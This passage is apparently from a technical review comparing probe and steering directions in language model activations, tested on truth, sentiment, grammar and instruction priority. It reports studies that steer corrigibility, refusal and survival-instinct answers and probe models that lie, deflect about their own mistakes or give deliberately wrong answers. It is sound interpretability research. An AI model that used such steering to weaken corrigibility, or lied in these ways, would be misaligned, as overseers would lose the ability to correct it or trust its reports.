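The prompt may link probability to the labels. Its example labeled FALSE is an improbable translation and its example labeled TRUE is a probable one, so a model that judged only probability would also complete the pattern correctly. Negated translations could separate the two explanations, because truth and probability have a correlation of −0.89 there. Pushing along the direction should still favor TRUE if the direction represents truth, but not if it represents probability.

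The correlation also can't explain why the method mattered so much. Logistic regression on the same passages, tested on the same Spanish statements, had effects of only 0.05 and 0.08 on the 13B model. The difference of means between likely and unlikely passages may be long and overlap somewhat with a direction the judgment depends on. Li and colleagues included random directions in their comparison, and random directions of equal length would help here too, by showing how much adding any vector of that length changes these answers.

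Given that row, a large effect on this test is weak evidence that a direction represents truth. Truth and probability also correlate at 0.85 in the city statements, so the difference of means computed from those statements probably includes a shift in predictability. That shift could account for some of its advantage over logistic regression.

### Four probes on 16 models

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, tested 16 open models of about 3 to 14 billion parameters from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. They used three datasets, about cities, medical treatments and word meanings, which gives 48 combinations of model and dataset. Each dataset has true statements, false statements, and statements about invented things, such as the city of Staakess, which the models can't have learned about.

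They compared directions from four probes:

- The difference of means separates true statements from false ones.
- TTPD, a probe that Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler introduced in *Truth is Universal* (2024), combines a truth direction with a second direction for whether the statement contains "not".
- A support vector machine, a classifier that looks for a wide gap between classes, separates true statements from both false and invented ones.
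- sAwMIL, the paper's own method, trains a similar classifier on every token of a statement and selects the tokens that carry the signal.

In the steering test, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad cut off each statement just before the words that make it true or false, as in "The city of Riga is in". They add or subtract the direction at the last token and measure the log-probability of the correct ending, "Latvia", and of a random ending with the same number of tokens. Let A be the change in log-probability when they add the direction, and B the change when they subtract it. The effect is A − B for the correct ending minus A − B for the random one, so it is zero if steering changes the log-probability of both endings equally. They divide the effect by the residual standard deviation to make different models comparable. The resulting values are on a different scale from those of Marks and Tegmark.

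| Direction | Effect, dose 1 | Effect, dose 3 | Significant cases at dose 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.07 | 0.16 | 24 of 48 |
| Support vector machine | 0.25 | 0.33 | 34 of 48 |
| TTPD | 0.33 | 0.41 | 40 of 48 |
| sAwMIL | 0.35 | 0.44 | 41 of 48 |

The difference of means ranks last by a wide margin. Even at triple the dose, it stayed below every other method at a single dose, and its 95 percent interval, from 0.12 to 0.19, didn't overlap with any of theirs. This result seriously challenges the early ranking because it covers a range of models and includes a control for general disturbance.

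It is uncertain how far the model's activations were pushed in the difference-of-means test, and whether they were pushed along the difference of means, D. In the paper's pseudocode, this probe scores statements with S⁻¹D, the Fisher discriminant, but lists D as its coefficient vector. If the push followed D, the early ranking failed in this test. If it followed S⁻¹D, the test didn't include the difference of means. The results for TTPD make D more likely. In the same pseudocode, TTPD finds its truth direction by least squares, which gives the Fisher discriminant when applied to the same true and false labels. If the push had followed S⁻¹D, the two truth directions would have been nearly identical and unlikely to have such different effects, unless TTPD's second direction or the size of the push made the difference.

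Each dose is a multiple of the standard deviation of the probe's scores. When the scores come from S⁻¹D and the push runs along D, that standard deviation doesn't measure how widely the activations vary along D. A dose of 3 could therefore be a much shorter or longer push for the difference of means than for another probe. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad note that effects still depended on the scale of the scores after they calibrated the dose, so they normalize the results.

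The methods also used different labels. Counting invented statements as negative examples changes the class averages, so the last two probes would probably find different directions from the first two even with the same estimator. Label differences affect the comparison between the difference of means and TTPD less, though TTPD also uses labels for negation.

The probes were also trained on different tokens. Three used only the last token of a complete statement, but the push was applied earlier, before the statement had a truth value. Only sAwMIL's training data included tokens from that part of a statement. This could favor sAwMIL, but it can't explain why the support vector machine and TTPD also beat the difference of means.

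The effect is an absolute value, so a "true" direction that made correct endings less likely would count as much as one that made them more likely. The results therefore measure whether a direction affects correct endings differently from random ones. A researcher who wants more truthful answers also needs the sign of the effect.

### Whether the early ranking survives

The difference of means does not always steer truth best. Its large lead on the 13B model shrank to a few hundredths on the 70B model, and the order reversed in the tests on 16 models. There is better evidence for the narrower claim that a direction chosen to detect truth can be weak for steering. Sadeghi and Becker found this in newer Llama, Qwen and Gemma models when they compared directions at equal side effects, although the order reversed in Gemma when the probing and steering texts were matched.

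The three main experiments also used different tasks. Li and colleagues scored free answers to misleading questions, Marks and Tegmark scored judgments of finished statements, and Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad scored the probability of a correct ending. A model could use different information for each task, so the same direction might not have the largest effect in all three.

Several results suggest that models represent truth along more than one direction. In one example attention head, Li and colleagues trained a second probe at a right angle to the first, and it still classified answers better than chance. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad found that their directions for "true" and "false" were not opposites, which they would be if truth lay on a single axis. *From Directions to Cones* (2025) reports that responses to factual statements in several model families are controlled by cones, which are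 sets containing every positive combination of several directions. Interventions with these cones reliably reversed the responses and left unrelated behavior intact.

If many directions can reverse an answer, two estimators can find different directions that both have a real effect. Which one ranks higher would then depend on how strongly the task responds to each part of the cone. Researchers could test this by pushing one model along all the directions in these experiments, with side effects held equal, and scoring its free answers, judgments and completions together.

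## Does the ranking hold for refusal, corrigibility, sentiment and instruction priority?

Steering with the difference of means usually changes a model's behavior more than steering with a principal component. Studies differ on whether it also beats a trained classifier, and the result depends partly on the length of the steering vector and the classifier's regularization penalty.

### Seven behaviors in one Llama model

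Im and Li tested four estimators on Llama 2 7B Chat, with multiple-choice questions like those of Panickssery and colleagues. The questions covered seven behaviors: coordination with other AIs, corrigibility, refusal, self-awareness as an AI, survival instinct, wealth seeking, and choosing one box in Newcomb's problem, a decision theory puzzle. Every estimator used the same pairs and was tested at layer 13. Im and Li used validation questions to choose each estimator's multiplier from six values between 0.5 and 3, then measured the average probability of the target answer on new questions. They repeated the test with negative multipliers, which should make the target answer less likely.

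In each cell below, the first number is the probability in percent after steering toward the behavior, and the second is the probability after steering away from it.

| Behavior | Difference of means | Classifier | PCA of differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination | 68.9, 13.9 | 41.7, 21.3 | 46.7, 24.3 |
| Corrigibility | 85.7, 24.3 | 79.5, 37.1 | 64.3, 51.5 |
| One box | 65.1, 31.9 | 54.0, 36.8 | 50.8, 41.3 |
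| Refusal | 87.5, 23.3 | 79.2, 48.7 | 64.5, 63.0 |
| Self-awareness | 64.9, 14.4 | 40.3, 17.6 | 36.2, 32.6 |
| Survival instinct | 61.7, 22.1 | 43.1, 34.5 | 54.5, 33.7 |
| Wealth seeking | 63.8, 28.2 | 55.8, 35.9 | 53.7, 44.2 |

In every row, the difference of means had the highest score when steering toward the behavior and the lowest when steering away from it. The gap between its two scores averaged 49 points, compared with 23 for the classifier, 11 for PCA of differences and 8 for PCA of all activations. Im and Li see this as support for their theorem that the difference of means is the best fixed shift, although the theorem concerns distances between activations.

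The refusal scores measure only which answer letter the model prefers on these questions, not whether it would refuse a harmful request.

### Were the pushes long enough?

The four vectors had very different lengths. Im and Li left the difference of means unscaled, so a multiplier of 1 moves the average negative activation onto the average positive one. They scaled the classifier's direction to one standard deviation of the activations along it, and the principal components to a length of 1.

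This rule shortens the classifier's push. Suppose the two classes are equally large and their averages lie a distance g apart along the classifier's direction. The standard deviation along that direction is √(g²/4 + v), where v is the variance within each class. If the classes separate cleanly, v is small and the standard deviation is slightly more than g/2. The largest multiplier, 3, then moves an activation by about 1.5g along the classifier's direction, but by three times the distance between the class averages along the difference of means.

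Im and Li note that the two methods found similar directions for corrigibility, and they attribute the classifier's smaller effect to its much shorter vector. The difference between the scores of 85.7 and 79.5 is therefore partly due to vector length. Length doesn't easily explain the self-awareness results, because a vector that was only too short should have a weaker effect in both directions, and the classifier's vector lowered the score almost as far as the difference of means did but hardly raised it.

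The comparison may not have tested the principal components fairly, because steering along them seems to have barely changed the model's behavior. On refusal, steering in opposite directions along the PCA of differences component produced scores only 1.4 points apart. Im and Li don't report unsteered scores for the full test set, but Panickssery and colleagues measured an unsteered average of 0.64 on corrigibility questions in the same model. The two PCA methods scored about the same, 64.3 and 63.9 percent, when steering toward corrigibility.

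We can't tell from these numbers whether the direction was wrong or the push too short. For corrigibility, we have separate evidence against the direction, because the classes don't separate along either principal component. But short pushes were sometimes enough. On survival instinct, the answers differed by 21 points between opposite pushes with PCA of differences, compared with 9 with the classifier. A fairer test would give all the vectors equal lengths or equal side effects, include random directions, and choose the layer separately for each method, since the layer comparison that Im and Li report used only the difference of means.

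### Answers that were already right, and answers in free text

Im and Li also tested steering on questions where the unsteered model already favored the target answer. The difference of means lowered the target's probability for all seven behaviors, by 44 points for corrigibility, while the classifier raised it for all seven, by 1 to 12 points. They explain that a vector computed to move negative activations toward positive ones doesn't account for activations that are already positive.

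The 44-point drop is hard to reconcile with the main result. After it, accuracy on these questions could be at most 56 percent, so the overall average could reach 85.7 percent only if they made up less than a third of the test. Yet the model probably answered about 62 percent of the corrigibility questions correctly without steering, because its accuracy was 62 percent after steering in either direction along PCA of all activations. The two analyses may have used different multipliers or different questions.

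The ranking also changed when the model wrote its own answers. GPT-4 scored each answer for the behavior on a ten-point scale, and Im and Li compared the scores at multipliers of 1 and −1. For corrigibility, the classifier changed the score by 7.6 points and the difference of means changed it by 2.3. The classifier also had a larger effect on wealth seeking (2.5 points versus 0.4) and survival instinct (1.5 versus 0.9). The difference of means had a larger effect on the other four behaviors.

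Refusal shows how this kind of score can mislead. The difference of means changed it by only 0.4 and the classifier by 0, because the underlying scores were between 9.6 and 10 whichever direction Im and Li steered. Both PCA methods scored about 4.5. If that is close to the unsteered level, the difference of means and the classifier raised the refusal score to at or near its maximum in both directions. The steering may have damaged the answers so badly that GPT-4 scored them as refusals.

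### Sentiment and grammar in template texts

Two earlier comparisons avoided the choice of multiplier by swapping components between texts, as DAS does.

Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, studied short film reviews made from one template, with a positive or negative adjective and a matching verb. They computed each direction from the activations at the adjective. In the first layer of GPT-2 Small, the difference-of-means direction had a cosine similarity of 0.99 with the direction from logistic regression, 0.95 with PCA, 0.87 with DAS and 0.83 with k-means. They conclude that all five methods approximate the same direction with some noise.

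They ran the swaps in Pythia 1.4B, an open model. The table shows the average change in the model's margin between positive and negative completions, and how often its preferred completion flipped. The directions came from the template reviews, but the last two columns show results on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of phrases from real reviews.

| Direction | Margin, template | Flips, template | Margin, real reviews | Flips, real reviews |
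|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 109.8% | 100.0% | 47.0% | 53.5% |
| Logistic regression | 71.1% | 86.4% | 30.8% | 16.8% |
| Difference of means | 73.9% | 81.8% | 27.5% | 17.4% |
| K-means | 67.2% | 72.7% | 22.1% | 14.8% |
| PCA | 62.7% | 72.7% | 17.8% | 12.3% |
| Random | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.6% |

Logistic regression and the difference of means each beat the other in two columns, so neither is clearly better. PCA does worse than both in every column, though the gap is smaller than in Im and Li's test. Even directions that are close together can differ in how well they detect a concept. When GPT-4 judged the words that scored highest and lowest in ordinary web text, logistic regression was right on 89 percent and the difference of means on 80 percent. Directions with a cosine of 0.99 are still about 8 degrees apart, and the test used only the top and bottom 0.1 percent of scores.

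*CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) used 29 English grammar tasks and nine Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In one task, the correct next word is "is" after "The author near the senators" and "are" after "The authors near the senators". Arora et al. swapped the component along a direction and measured the change in the log-odds of the two continuations. For each layer, they took the result from the part of the sentence where the swap worked best, then averaged these results over layers.

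In the largest model, the average change was 9.95 for DAS, 3.42 for the probe, 2.91 for the difference of means, 1.87 for k-means, 1.81 for PCA and 0.27 for the Fisher discriminant. A random direction scored 0.01. The probe beat the difference of means in all nine models, which reverses the order in Im and Li's multiple-choice test.

DAS has an advantage because it trains on the model's output. Arora and colleagues therefore replaced the correct continuations with two arbitrary words, "dog" and "give", and subtracted each method's effect on this control task from its effect on the real one. After this subtraction, DAS fell to 2.48 in the largest model, below the difference of means (2.85) and the probe (3.79).

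The probe's lead depended on its penalty. For the three smallest models, Arora and colleagues used separate examples to choose the penalty that gave the largest effect on the output. For the larger models, they reported the better of two penalties.

| Model | Probe without a penalty | Probe with the best penalty | Difference of means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 14M | 0.85 | 1.18 | 1.04 |
| Pythia 31M | 1.77 | 2.26 | 1.80 |
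| Pythia 70M | 1.72 | 2.70 | 2.12 |

Without a penalty, the probe would have done worse than the difference of means in all three models. The probe scores come from the tuning examples and the others from the final test, so small differences mean little. The pattern still fits Sadeghi and Becker's finding that intermediate penalties often worked best for steering. At the strongest penalty they tried on the 14M model, the probe scored 1.05, almost the same as the difference of means, as one would expect if the penalty had turned the probe's direction toward D.

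The Fisher discriminant may score low partly because texts differ little along its direction, which makes the swaps small, as with Emneby and colleagues' unpenalized probe.

### Five hundred concepts

In *AXBENCH*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared detection and steering for 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, at two layers in each of two Gemma 2 models. For each concept, they trained on 72 replies that GPT-4o mini wrote to include it and 72 ordinary replies from the Gemma model. The detection test also contained near misses, which used a related word in a different sense.

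Their steering test handles the length of the push better. They scaled every direction to length 1, then multiplied it by the largest score that any detection text reached along it and by one of 14 factors. They chose the factor separately for each method and concept using half of the test instructions, then scored the replies to the other half. A language model rated each reply from 0 to 2 on the presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a push that adds the concept but ruins the text scores badly.

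| Direction | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| PCA of differences between random pairs | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| PCA of texts with the concept | 0.652 | 0.105 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |

The difference of means and the probe detected concepts equally well, but the difference of means steered more than twice as well. The probe steered slightly worse than the two PCA methods, which were much poorer detectors. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, trains one direction both to detect the concept and to make the model produce text that contains it. It detected no better than the probe, but its steering score was more than five times the probe's.

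All of these directions steered weakly in absolute terms, whereas prompting the model to include the concept scored 0.894. The probe's result is also specific to how Wu and colleagues trained it. They labeled every token in a text that contained the concept as positive, including tokens unrelated to the concept.

### A nonlinear method

Beaglehole and colleagues found that regression outperformed the difference of means. Their own method, the recursive feature machine (RFM), starts by fitting a nonlinear predictor of the label to the activations. At each training activation, it computes the gradient, which is the direction in which the prediction rises fastest. It then multiplies each gradient by its transpose and averages the results. The top eigenvector of the resulting matrix is the direction that influences the predictions most. The next round uses this matrix to measure distances between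 activations, so the new predictor responds more to the directions that influenced the previous one. After several rounds, RFM uses the top eigenvector as the concept's direction.

RFM can be seen as generalizing a linear probe. A linear predictor with weights w has gradient w at every activation, so the matrix is wwᵀ and its top eigenvector points along w. RFM can find a different direction only when the label depends nonlinearly on the activations.

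In the main steering comparison, Beaglehole and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B to repeat a Python program and added a direction for JavaScript at every layer. GPT-4o rated the results from 1 to 5. RFM did best overall, and linear and logistic regression also did better than the difference of means and PCA. The ratings seem reliable, since 14 of the 15 programs with top marks ran and passed their tests, and the other did too after the researchers removed an extra brace. On translation between human languages, all the methods got similar ratings.

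Beaglehole and colleagues attribute the order to regression's advantage over unsupervised methods, but the difference of means uses the same labels as regression. The result is better described as showing that fitting the labels closely helped steering on this task. AxBench found the opposite for its 500 concepts. Adding a direction at every layer may also have affected the result, because each addition changes the activations that the next layer receives.

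RFM's advantage was less consistent in detection. When Beaglehole and colleagues used the best single layer of Llama-3.1-8B, RFM had the highest F1 score (which balances missed cases against false alarms) on four of seven tests. Linear or logistic regression scored highest on the other three.

### When the system prompt and the user disagree

Instruction priority concerns whose instructions a model follows when they conflict. For example, the system prompt, which contains the developer's instructions and comes before the conversation, may require JSON while the user asks for plain text. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) built 41 such conflicts and automatically checked which side the model followed. Llama-3.1-8B followed the system prompt in only 10 percent of them.

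Each method produced a direction to predict the outcome from the activation at the prompt's last token. At each method's best layer, accuracy was 97 percent for the covariance-corrected mean (the Fisher discriminant with a very small penalty), 92 percent for logistic regression and 81 percent for the difference of means. A classifier given only the type of conflict and the style of the prompts reached 80 percent, so the difference of means added almost nothing beyond that information.

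The directions were also far apart. Averaged over layers, the absolute cosine between the difference of means and the covariance-corrected mean was 0.02, about what two random directions would have. It was 0.07 between the difference of means and logistic regression, and 0.30 between logistic regression and the covariance-corrected mean.

Balp-Straffon and colleagues tested steering on four conflicts: JSON or plain text, bulleted or numbered lists, past or present tense, and "Hello" or "Greetings" as the first word. They generated 768 replies per setting. They excluded broken replies because one setting had seemed to increase obedience to the system prompt even though 98 percent of its replies were repetition loops. The table shows the share of the remaining replies that followed the system prompt.

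| Direction added | Share following the system prompt |
|---|---|
| None | 0.132 |
| Covariance-corrected mean | 0.156 |
| Logistic probe for one conflict, strength 5 | 0.11 to 0.26 |
| Average of the four probes, strength 5 | 0.395 |
| Average of the four probes, strength 7 | 0.530 |

The covariance-corrected mean separated the outcomes best at the layer used for steering, but steering along it barely changed them. It also caused refusals and repetition, so steering more strongly would probably not have helped. Steering along the average of the four logistic probes was much more effective, which is evidence against a general rule that classifier directions steer badly.

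Averaging the probes could help by shrinking the parts they don't share. Suppose each probe has a cosine of 0.3 with a direction that all four conflicts share, and the remaining parts of the probes are at right angles to one another. Averaging keeps the shared part and halves the length of the rest, so the cosine with the shared direction rises to 0.3/√(0.09 + 0.91/4), or 0.53. A push of the same length then moves the activation almost twice as far along the shared direction. Balp-Straffon and colleagues didn't measure whether this happened. They found that one probe trained on all four conflicts together steered less well than the average, although the two directions were close.

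The covariance-corrected mean may have steered weakly because its penalty was too small. Balp-Straffon and colleagues set the penalty to 0.000001. In Sadeghi and Becker's tests of the same model, the average within-class variance τ was about 0.01. If τ was similar in the conflict data, the penalty was only about 0.0001τ, far below the 0.1τ below which Sadeghi and Becker's directions hardly steered truthfulness.

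This evidence comes from one model and four conflicts about format or style. Steering succeeded 97 percent of the time in one list conflict but had almost no effect in two of the eight arrangements. The automatic tense check counted some future-tense replies as present tense, so the figure of 0.530 may be somewhat too high. Balp-Straffon and colleagues never steered with the plain difference of means, so it is unknown whether that would have beaten the averaged probes.

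### Which orderings recur

The difference of means steered better than PCA in Im and Li's tests, in both swap studies and in AxBench. Im and Li's result is the weakest evidence of these because the PCA vectors they added may have been too short. But the methods did about equally well at steering between human languages.

The Fisher discriminant with little or no penalty did badly in both of the studies here that included it, CausalGym and the study of instruction conflicts. This agrees with the findings of Sadeghi and Becker and of Emneby and colleagues for other concepts, so it is the better-supported warning about steering with a direction that detects a concept well.

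Neither the difference of means nor trained probes consistently did better. The difference of means won on multiple-choice behaviors and in AxBench, probes won on grammar and code, and the two were about even on sentiment. CausalGym's tuning results suggest that some of this disagreement comes from the probe's penalty, because the same kind of probe lost to the difference of means with no penalty but won with a well-chosen penalty. A comparison that uses only one penalty therefore can't show that probes in general steer worse.

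## When do the methods agree?

Two estimators can produce directions that are similar, that flag the same texts, or that change the model's behavior in similar ways. Agreement in one of these respects does not guarantee agreement in another, and very different directions sometimes have similar effects.

### Nearly identical directions

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* compares logistic regression with the difference of means for two traits in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and Qwen3.6-27B. The honesty data came from 50 scenarios in which the model had made a mistake, such as missing a security flaw in a code review, and an affected user asked about it. Two system prompts told the model either to report truthfully or to deflect. The compassion data came from 50 emotionally difficult messages, with compassionate and dismissive replies. The researchers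 averaged the activations over each reply and computed a direction with each method at every layer.

| Trait | Model | Average cosine | Equivalent angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compassion | Llama | 0.99 | 8° |
| Compassion | Qwen | 0.98 | 11° |
| Honesty | Llama | 0.94 | 20° |
| Honesty | Qwen | 0.80 | 37° |

The formulas give two conditions for such close agreement: activations that vary about equally in every direction, or a strong penalty on the probe.

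The paper's explanation is instead that the honest and dishonest replies overlap more in Qwen, and that when classes overlap, logistic regression rotates its boundary to classify more texts correctly.

Overlap between the classes does not by itself rotate the boundary. In the corrigibility example, the Fisher discriminant S⁻¹D is 39 degrees from the difference of means D. Moving the class averages five times as far apart along D would raise the AUROC along D from 0.74 to 0.999, but the direction of S⁻¹D would stay the same. Training accuracy is also unlikely to explain the difference in direction, because some linear rule can almost always separate 100 honesty replies perfectly in thousands of dimensions.

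### How overlap acts through the penalty

Overlap matters once the probe has a penalty. Suppose training minimizes the average logistic loss plus (λ/2)‖w‖², and let r be the probability that the probe assigns to a text's wrong label. Setting the derivative to zero shows that w is proportional to the sum of r·h over the texts with the behavior, minus the same sum over the texts without it. The total of r is equal in the two classes, so w points along a difference of weighted means. Texts that are harder for the probe to classify get more weight in these means, whereas the ordinary difference of means counts every text equally.

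For Gaussian classes of equal size with the same covariance, the resulting direction belongs to the family (S + kI)⁻¹D, with

k = λ / (average of r(1 − r)).

When a probe classifies most texts confidently and correctly, r(1 − r) is small and k is large. The same λ therefore acts as a stronger penalty when the classes are well separated. Because r depends on w, we have to solve for k numerically. With λ = 0.1, k is about 0.5 in the corrigibility example and the angle from D is 36 degrees. If the class averages were five times as far apart, k would be about 3.6 and the angle would be 25 degrees. Without a penalty, the angle would be 39 degrees in both cases.

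The paper is probably right that overlap goes with disagreement between the methods, but the penalty is a more likely reason than the search for accuracy. Weakening the penalty would test this, and should move even the compassion directions apart. Differences in activation scale between the models could also change how strongly a fixed penalty acts, but they can't easily explain the gap within Qwen, where the penalty setting was the same for both traits.

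For the instruction conflicts that Balp-Straffon and colleagues studied, however, the same two estimators gave nearly perpendicular directions. The activations in that study came from before the model replied, whereas the compassion and honesty activations came from replies that already showed the trait or its opposite.

The April 2026 paper suggests that logistic regression may be better when classes are hard to separate. Its steering experiments don't test this, because they all use the logistic direction. A clearer advantage is that logistic regression also provides a threshold, which two of the paper's steering methods use to decide which tokens to change.

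### Close directions can flag different texts

Two directions with a cosine similarity of 0.99 can still differ in how well they detect a behavior. Suppose the behavior raises the first number in an activation by 2, and this number has a variance of 1 within each class. The second number is unrelated to the behavior and has a variance of 100. The direction (1, 0) has an AUROC of 0.92. The direction (0.99, 0.14) has an AUROC of only 0.79, because even a small weight on the second number adds a lot of irrelevant variation. With classes of equal size, the correlation between the two directions' scores is 0.70.

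The effects of steering can also differ. If the model's behavior depends on the first number minus ten times the second, a push of length 1 along (1, 0) raises that difference by 1, but a push of the same length along (0.99, 0.14) lowers it by about 0.4.

Large weights on high-variance components could explain why Tigges and colleagues found different detection accuracy for two nearly identical sentiment directions. Conversely, changing the penalty can rotate a probe a long way without changing its scores much. The correlation between the scores is therefore a better measure of agreement in detection than the angle between the directions.

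### Lies that differ from the training examples

In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) compared several probes for detecting lies in Mistral-Small-3.1-24B. They trained the probes on separate examples, including direct fabrications, and tested them on four other kinds of lie. The table shows AUROC at about one-fifth and two-thirds of the model's depth, with logistic regression first in each cell and the difference of means second.

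| Kind of lie | One-fifth depth | Two-thirds depth |
|---|---|---|
| False claims about the model itself | 0.76, 0.62 | 0.84, 0.44 |
| Denying knowledge of a user's gender | 0.40, 0.44 | 0.56, 0.50 |
| Deliberately wrong answers in harmful contexts | 0.64, 0.62 | 0.31, 0.31 |
| Denying hazardous knowledge | 0.14, 0.14 | 0.13, 0.19 |

In tests by Moustafa and colleagues, the difference of means and plain logistic regression performed about equally on three of the four kinds of lie, with average AUROCs of 0.37 and 0.36. Across all four kinds, the averages were 0.41 and 0.47, a gap that comes entirely from false claims about the model itself. The researchers call the difference of means generally the weakest of the structured probes, their group of alternatives to plain logistic regression.

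Both overall averages are also below chance. When the model denied hazardous knowledge, both probes had an AUROC of 0.14, so they rated an honest answer as more deceptive than a lie in 86 percent of comparisons. Moustafa and colleagues suggest that the direction learned from simple fabrications is reversed for this kind of lie. Changing the estimator didn't correct this, so the training examples probably mattered more.

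The gap between the two methods narrowed when the researchers converted Gemma-2-27B's activations into the features of a sparse autoencoder, which expresses each activation as a long list of mostly zero values. On false claims about the model itself, the difference of means' AUROC rose from 0.53 to 0.63, while logistic regression's stayed at 0.67. This fits the earlier result that reading along the difference of means depends on the coordinates.

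Methods with similar AUROCs can also make very different decisions. For wrong answers in harmful contexts at the shallower layer, logistic regression had an AUROC of 0.64 and the difference of means had 0.62. At a threshold of 0.5, logistic regression caught 96 percent of the lies and the difference of means caught none. The difference comes from the threshold, which AUROC doesn't take into account. Logistic regression's result is less impressive than it looks, because if both classes have bell-shaped scores with the same spread, a probe with its AUROC that catches 96 percent of the lies would also flag about 89 percent of the honest answers.

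### Truth in other wordings and subjects

Estimators agree more closely on plain factual statements. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared logistic regression, the difference of means, a support vector machine and a small neural network. For eight Llama models, they trained each method on affirmative statements about six topics and tested it on the negated versions.

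The probes failed on every topic in both versions of Llama-2-7B and succeeded on every topic in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. From Llama-2-13B-Chat onward, the differences between the probes were negligible. Success required only an AUROC above 0.5, a low bar, but the results suggest that the choice of model mattered more than the choice of estimator.

A control experiment by Bao and colleagues supports this. On statements about animals, all four probes reached an AUROC of 1.0 with Llama-3.1-8B's trained weights, but only 0.50 to 0.58 when the weights were replaced with random ones. However, a perfect AUROC is weak evidence that the directions agree. The probes' performance also differed more on question answering, where the support vector machine classified best and gave the most reliable probabilities.

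In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026), Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto trained a logistic probe on correct and incorrect medical answers written in textbook style, in four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. The probe's AUROC fell by about 0.10 when the same facts appeared in other styles, such as clinical notes or casual language. It fell by 0.03 on new medical specialties, and by 0.12 and 0.21 on two other exam datasets.

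Mishra and colleagues also report that a difference of means matched the logistic probe at the same layer, while a small neural network gave no meaningful improvement. This supports the view that a linear direction captures most of the signal. The two linear probes could still misjudge different answers.

None of these three comparisons answers that question, because they report average performance instead of errors on individual texts. Two detectors that each classify 90 percent of texts correctly could make identical errors, or entirely different ones and so disagree on 20 percent of the texts. Researchers could count the texts on which the detectors disagree without running the models again.

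Two detectors could flag exactly the same texts and still steer a model differently, as Marks and Tegmark found for truth in the 13B model and Wu and colleagues found in AxBench.

### Why different vectors could have the same effect

Venkatesh and Kurapath found the opposite pattern for five traits: formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. The cosines between their differences of means and principal components were between −0.54 and 0.32, but steering Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with either direction at the middle layer gave similar outputs.

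Venkatesh and Kurapath compared the outputs using Cohen's d, the difference between two average classifier scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. The absolute value of d was below 0.27 in all ten combinations of trait and model. In eight of the ten it was below 0.2, which they treat as negligible.

They explain the similarity with a null-space argument. For a small push, the change in the model's output scores is approximately αJv, where v is the steering vector and α is its strength. The matrix J, called the Jacobian, records how each output score responds to each number in the activation. Its null space contains every vector v₀ for which Jv₀ = 0. Adding any such vector to v leaves the predicted change the same:

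J(v + v₀) = Jv + Jv₀ = Jv.

For example, if the output depends only on the first of two numbers, adding (1, 0) has the same effect as adding (1, 5), even though the cosine between these vectors is only 0.20. Whenever J has a null space, infinitely many directions are equivalent in this approximation, so behavior alone can't identify one of them as the model's representation.

The algebra is correct, but J changes from prompt to prompt. Two different vectors are equivalent on every prompt only if their difference lies in the null space of every J, and the proof doesn't show that such a difference exists. In practice, a difference with a very small effect on every prompt would be enough, so the claim could still be approximately true.

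To estimate the size of the null space, Venkatesh and Kurapath measured how activations vary, not how outputs respond. They collected activations from 200 prompts and counted the components above a fixed threshold, finding 57 to 63 in Llama's 4,096 dimensions. But 200 activations can vary in at most 199 dimensions, so at least 95 percent of the dimensions would appear to be in the null space of any model of that size. Also, a component can vary little across ordinary prompts even if changing the activations along it affects the output. They acknowledge that they didn't directly verify the connection between the null space defined by activation variance and the one defined by effects on outputs.

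### Random vectors changed the outputs too

Their own measurements of the output scores are evidence against a large null space. They added to v a random orthogonal vector of the same length. If that vector lay in the null space, the scores would not change. For formality in Qwen, steering with v moved the scores by 43.7 from their unsteered values, and adding the random vector moved them by another 40.9. For truthfulness, the distances were 113.1 and 118.2. Across the five traits, the second distance was 85 to 105 percent of the first in Qwen and 54 to 84 percent in Llama.

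Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasize a different ratio. They divide the change from adding the random vector by the distance between the scores under v and those under a random vector alone. The ratio was below 1 in every case, which they interpret as evidence that perpendicular additions disturb the model less than random directions do.

The ratio should be below 1 even without a null space. A random vector is almost perpendicular to v, so if it has the same length as v, the two are about √2 lengths apart. Adding the random vector to v moves v by only one length. If the model responded equally to every direction, the ratio would therefore be about 1/√2, or 0.71. The five ratios were 0.67 to 0.73 in Qwen and 0.47 to 0.68 in Llama, so Llama responded somewhat less to random directions but still responded to them.

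These results are compatible with small differences in the classifiers' scores. A random push may change which words the model predicts without making the text more formal or polite. If so, the vectors are equivalent for those traits but not for the output as a whole.

### Two weak vectors would also look equivalent

It is unclear whether the difference of means and the principal component moved behavior more than a random vector would. The reported effect sizes compare one steered output with another, but don't compare either vector with no steering or with a random vector alone. The paper charts scores at strengths from 0 to 3, but only for the difference of means, with and without a perpendicular vector added.

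The signs of the principal components suggest that their effects were weak. Three of the ten components have a negative cosine with the difference of means, so Venkatesh and Kurapath evidently didn't use the labels to choose the signs. In the linear approximation, reversing a vector reverses its effect. If the components had strong effects and random signs, all ten would match the effect of the difference of means only one time in 1,024, but weak effects would match regardless of sign.

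Another test added random perpendicular vectors to the difference of means, v, and the average d was 0.12 in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen. The added vectors had a length of 1, regardless of the length of v. If v were 10 units long, adding one would turn it by only 6 degrees, so similar behavior would be unsurprising.

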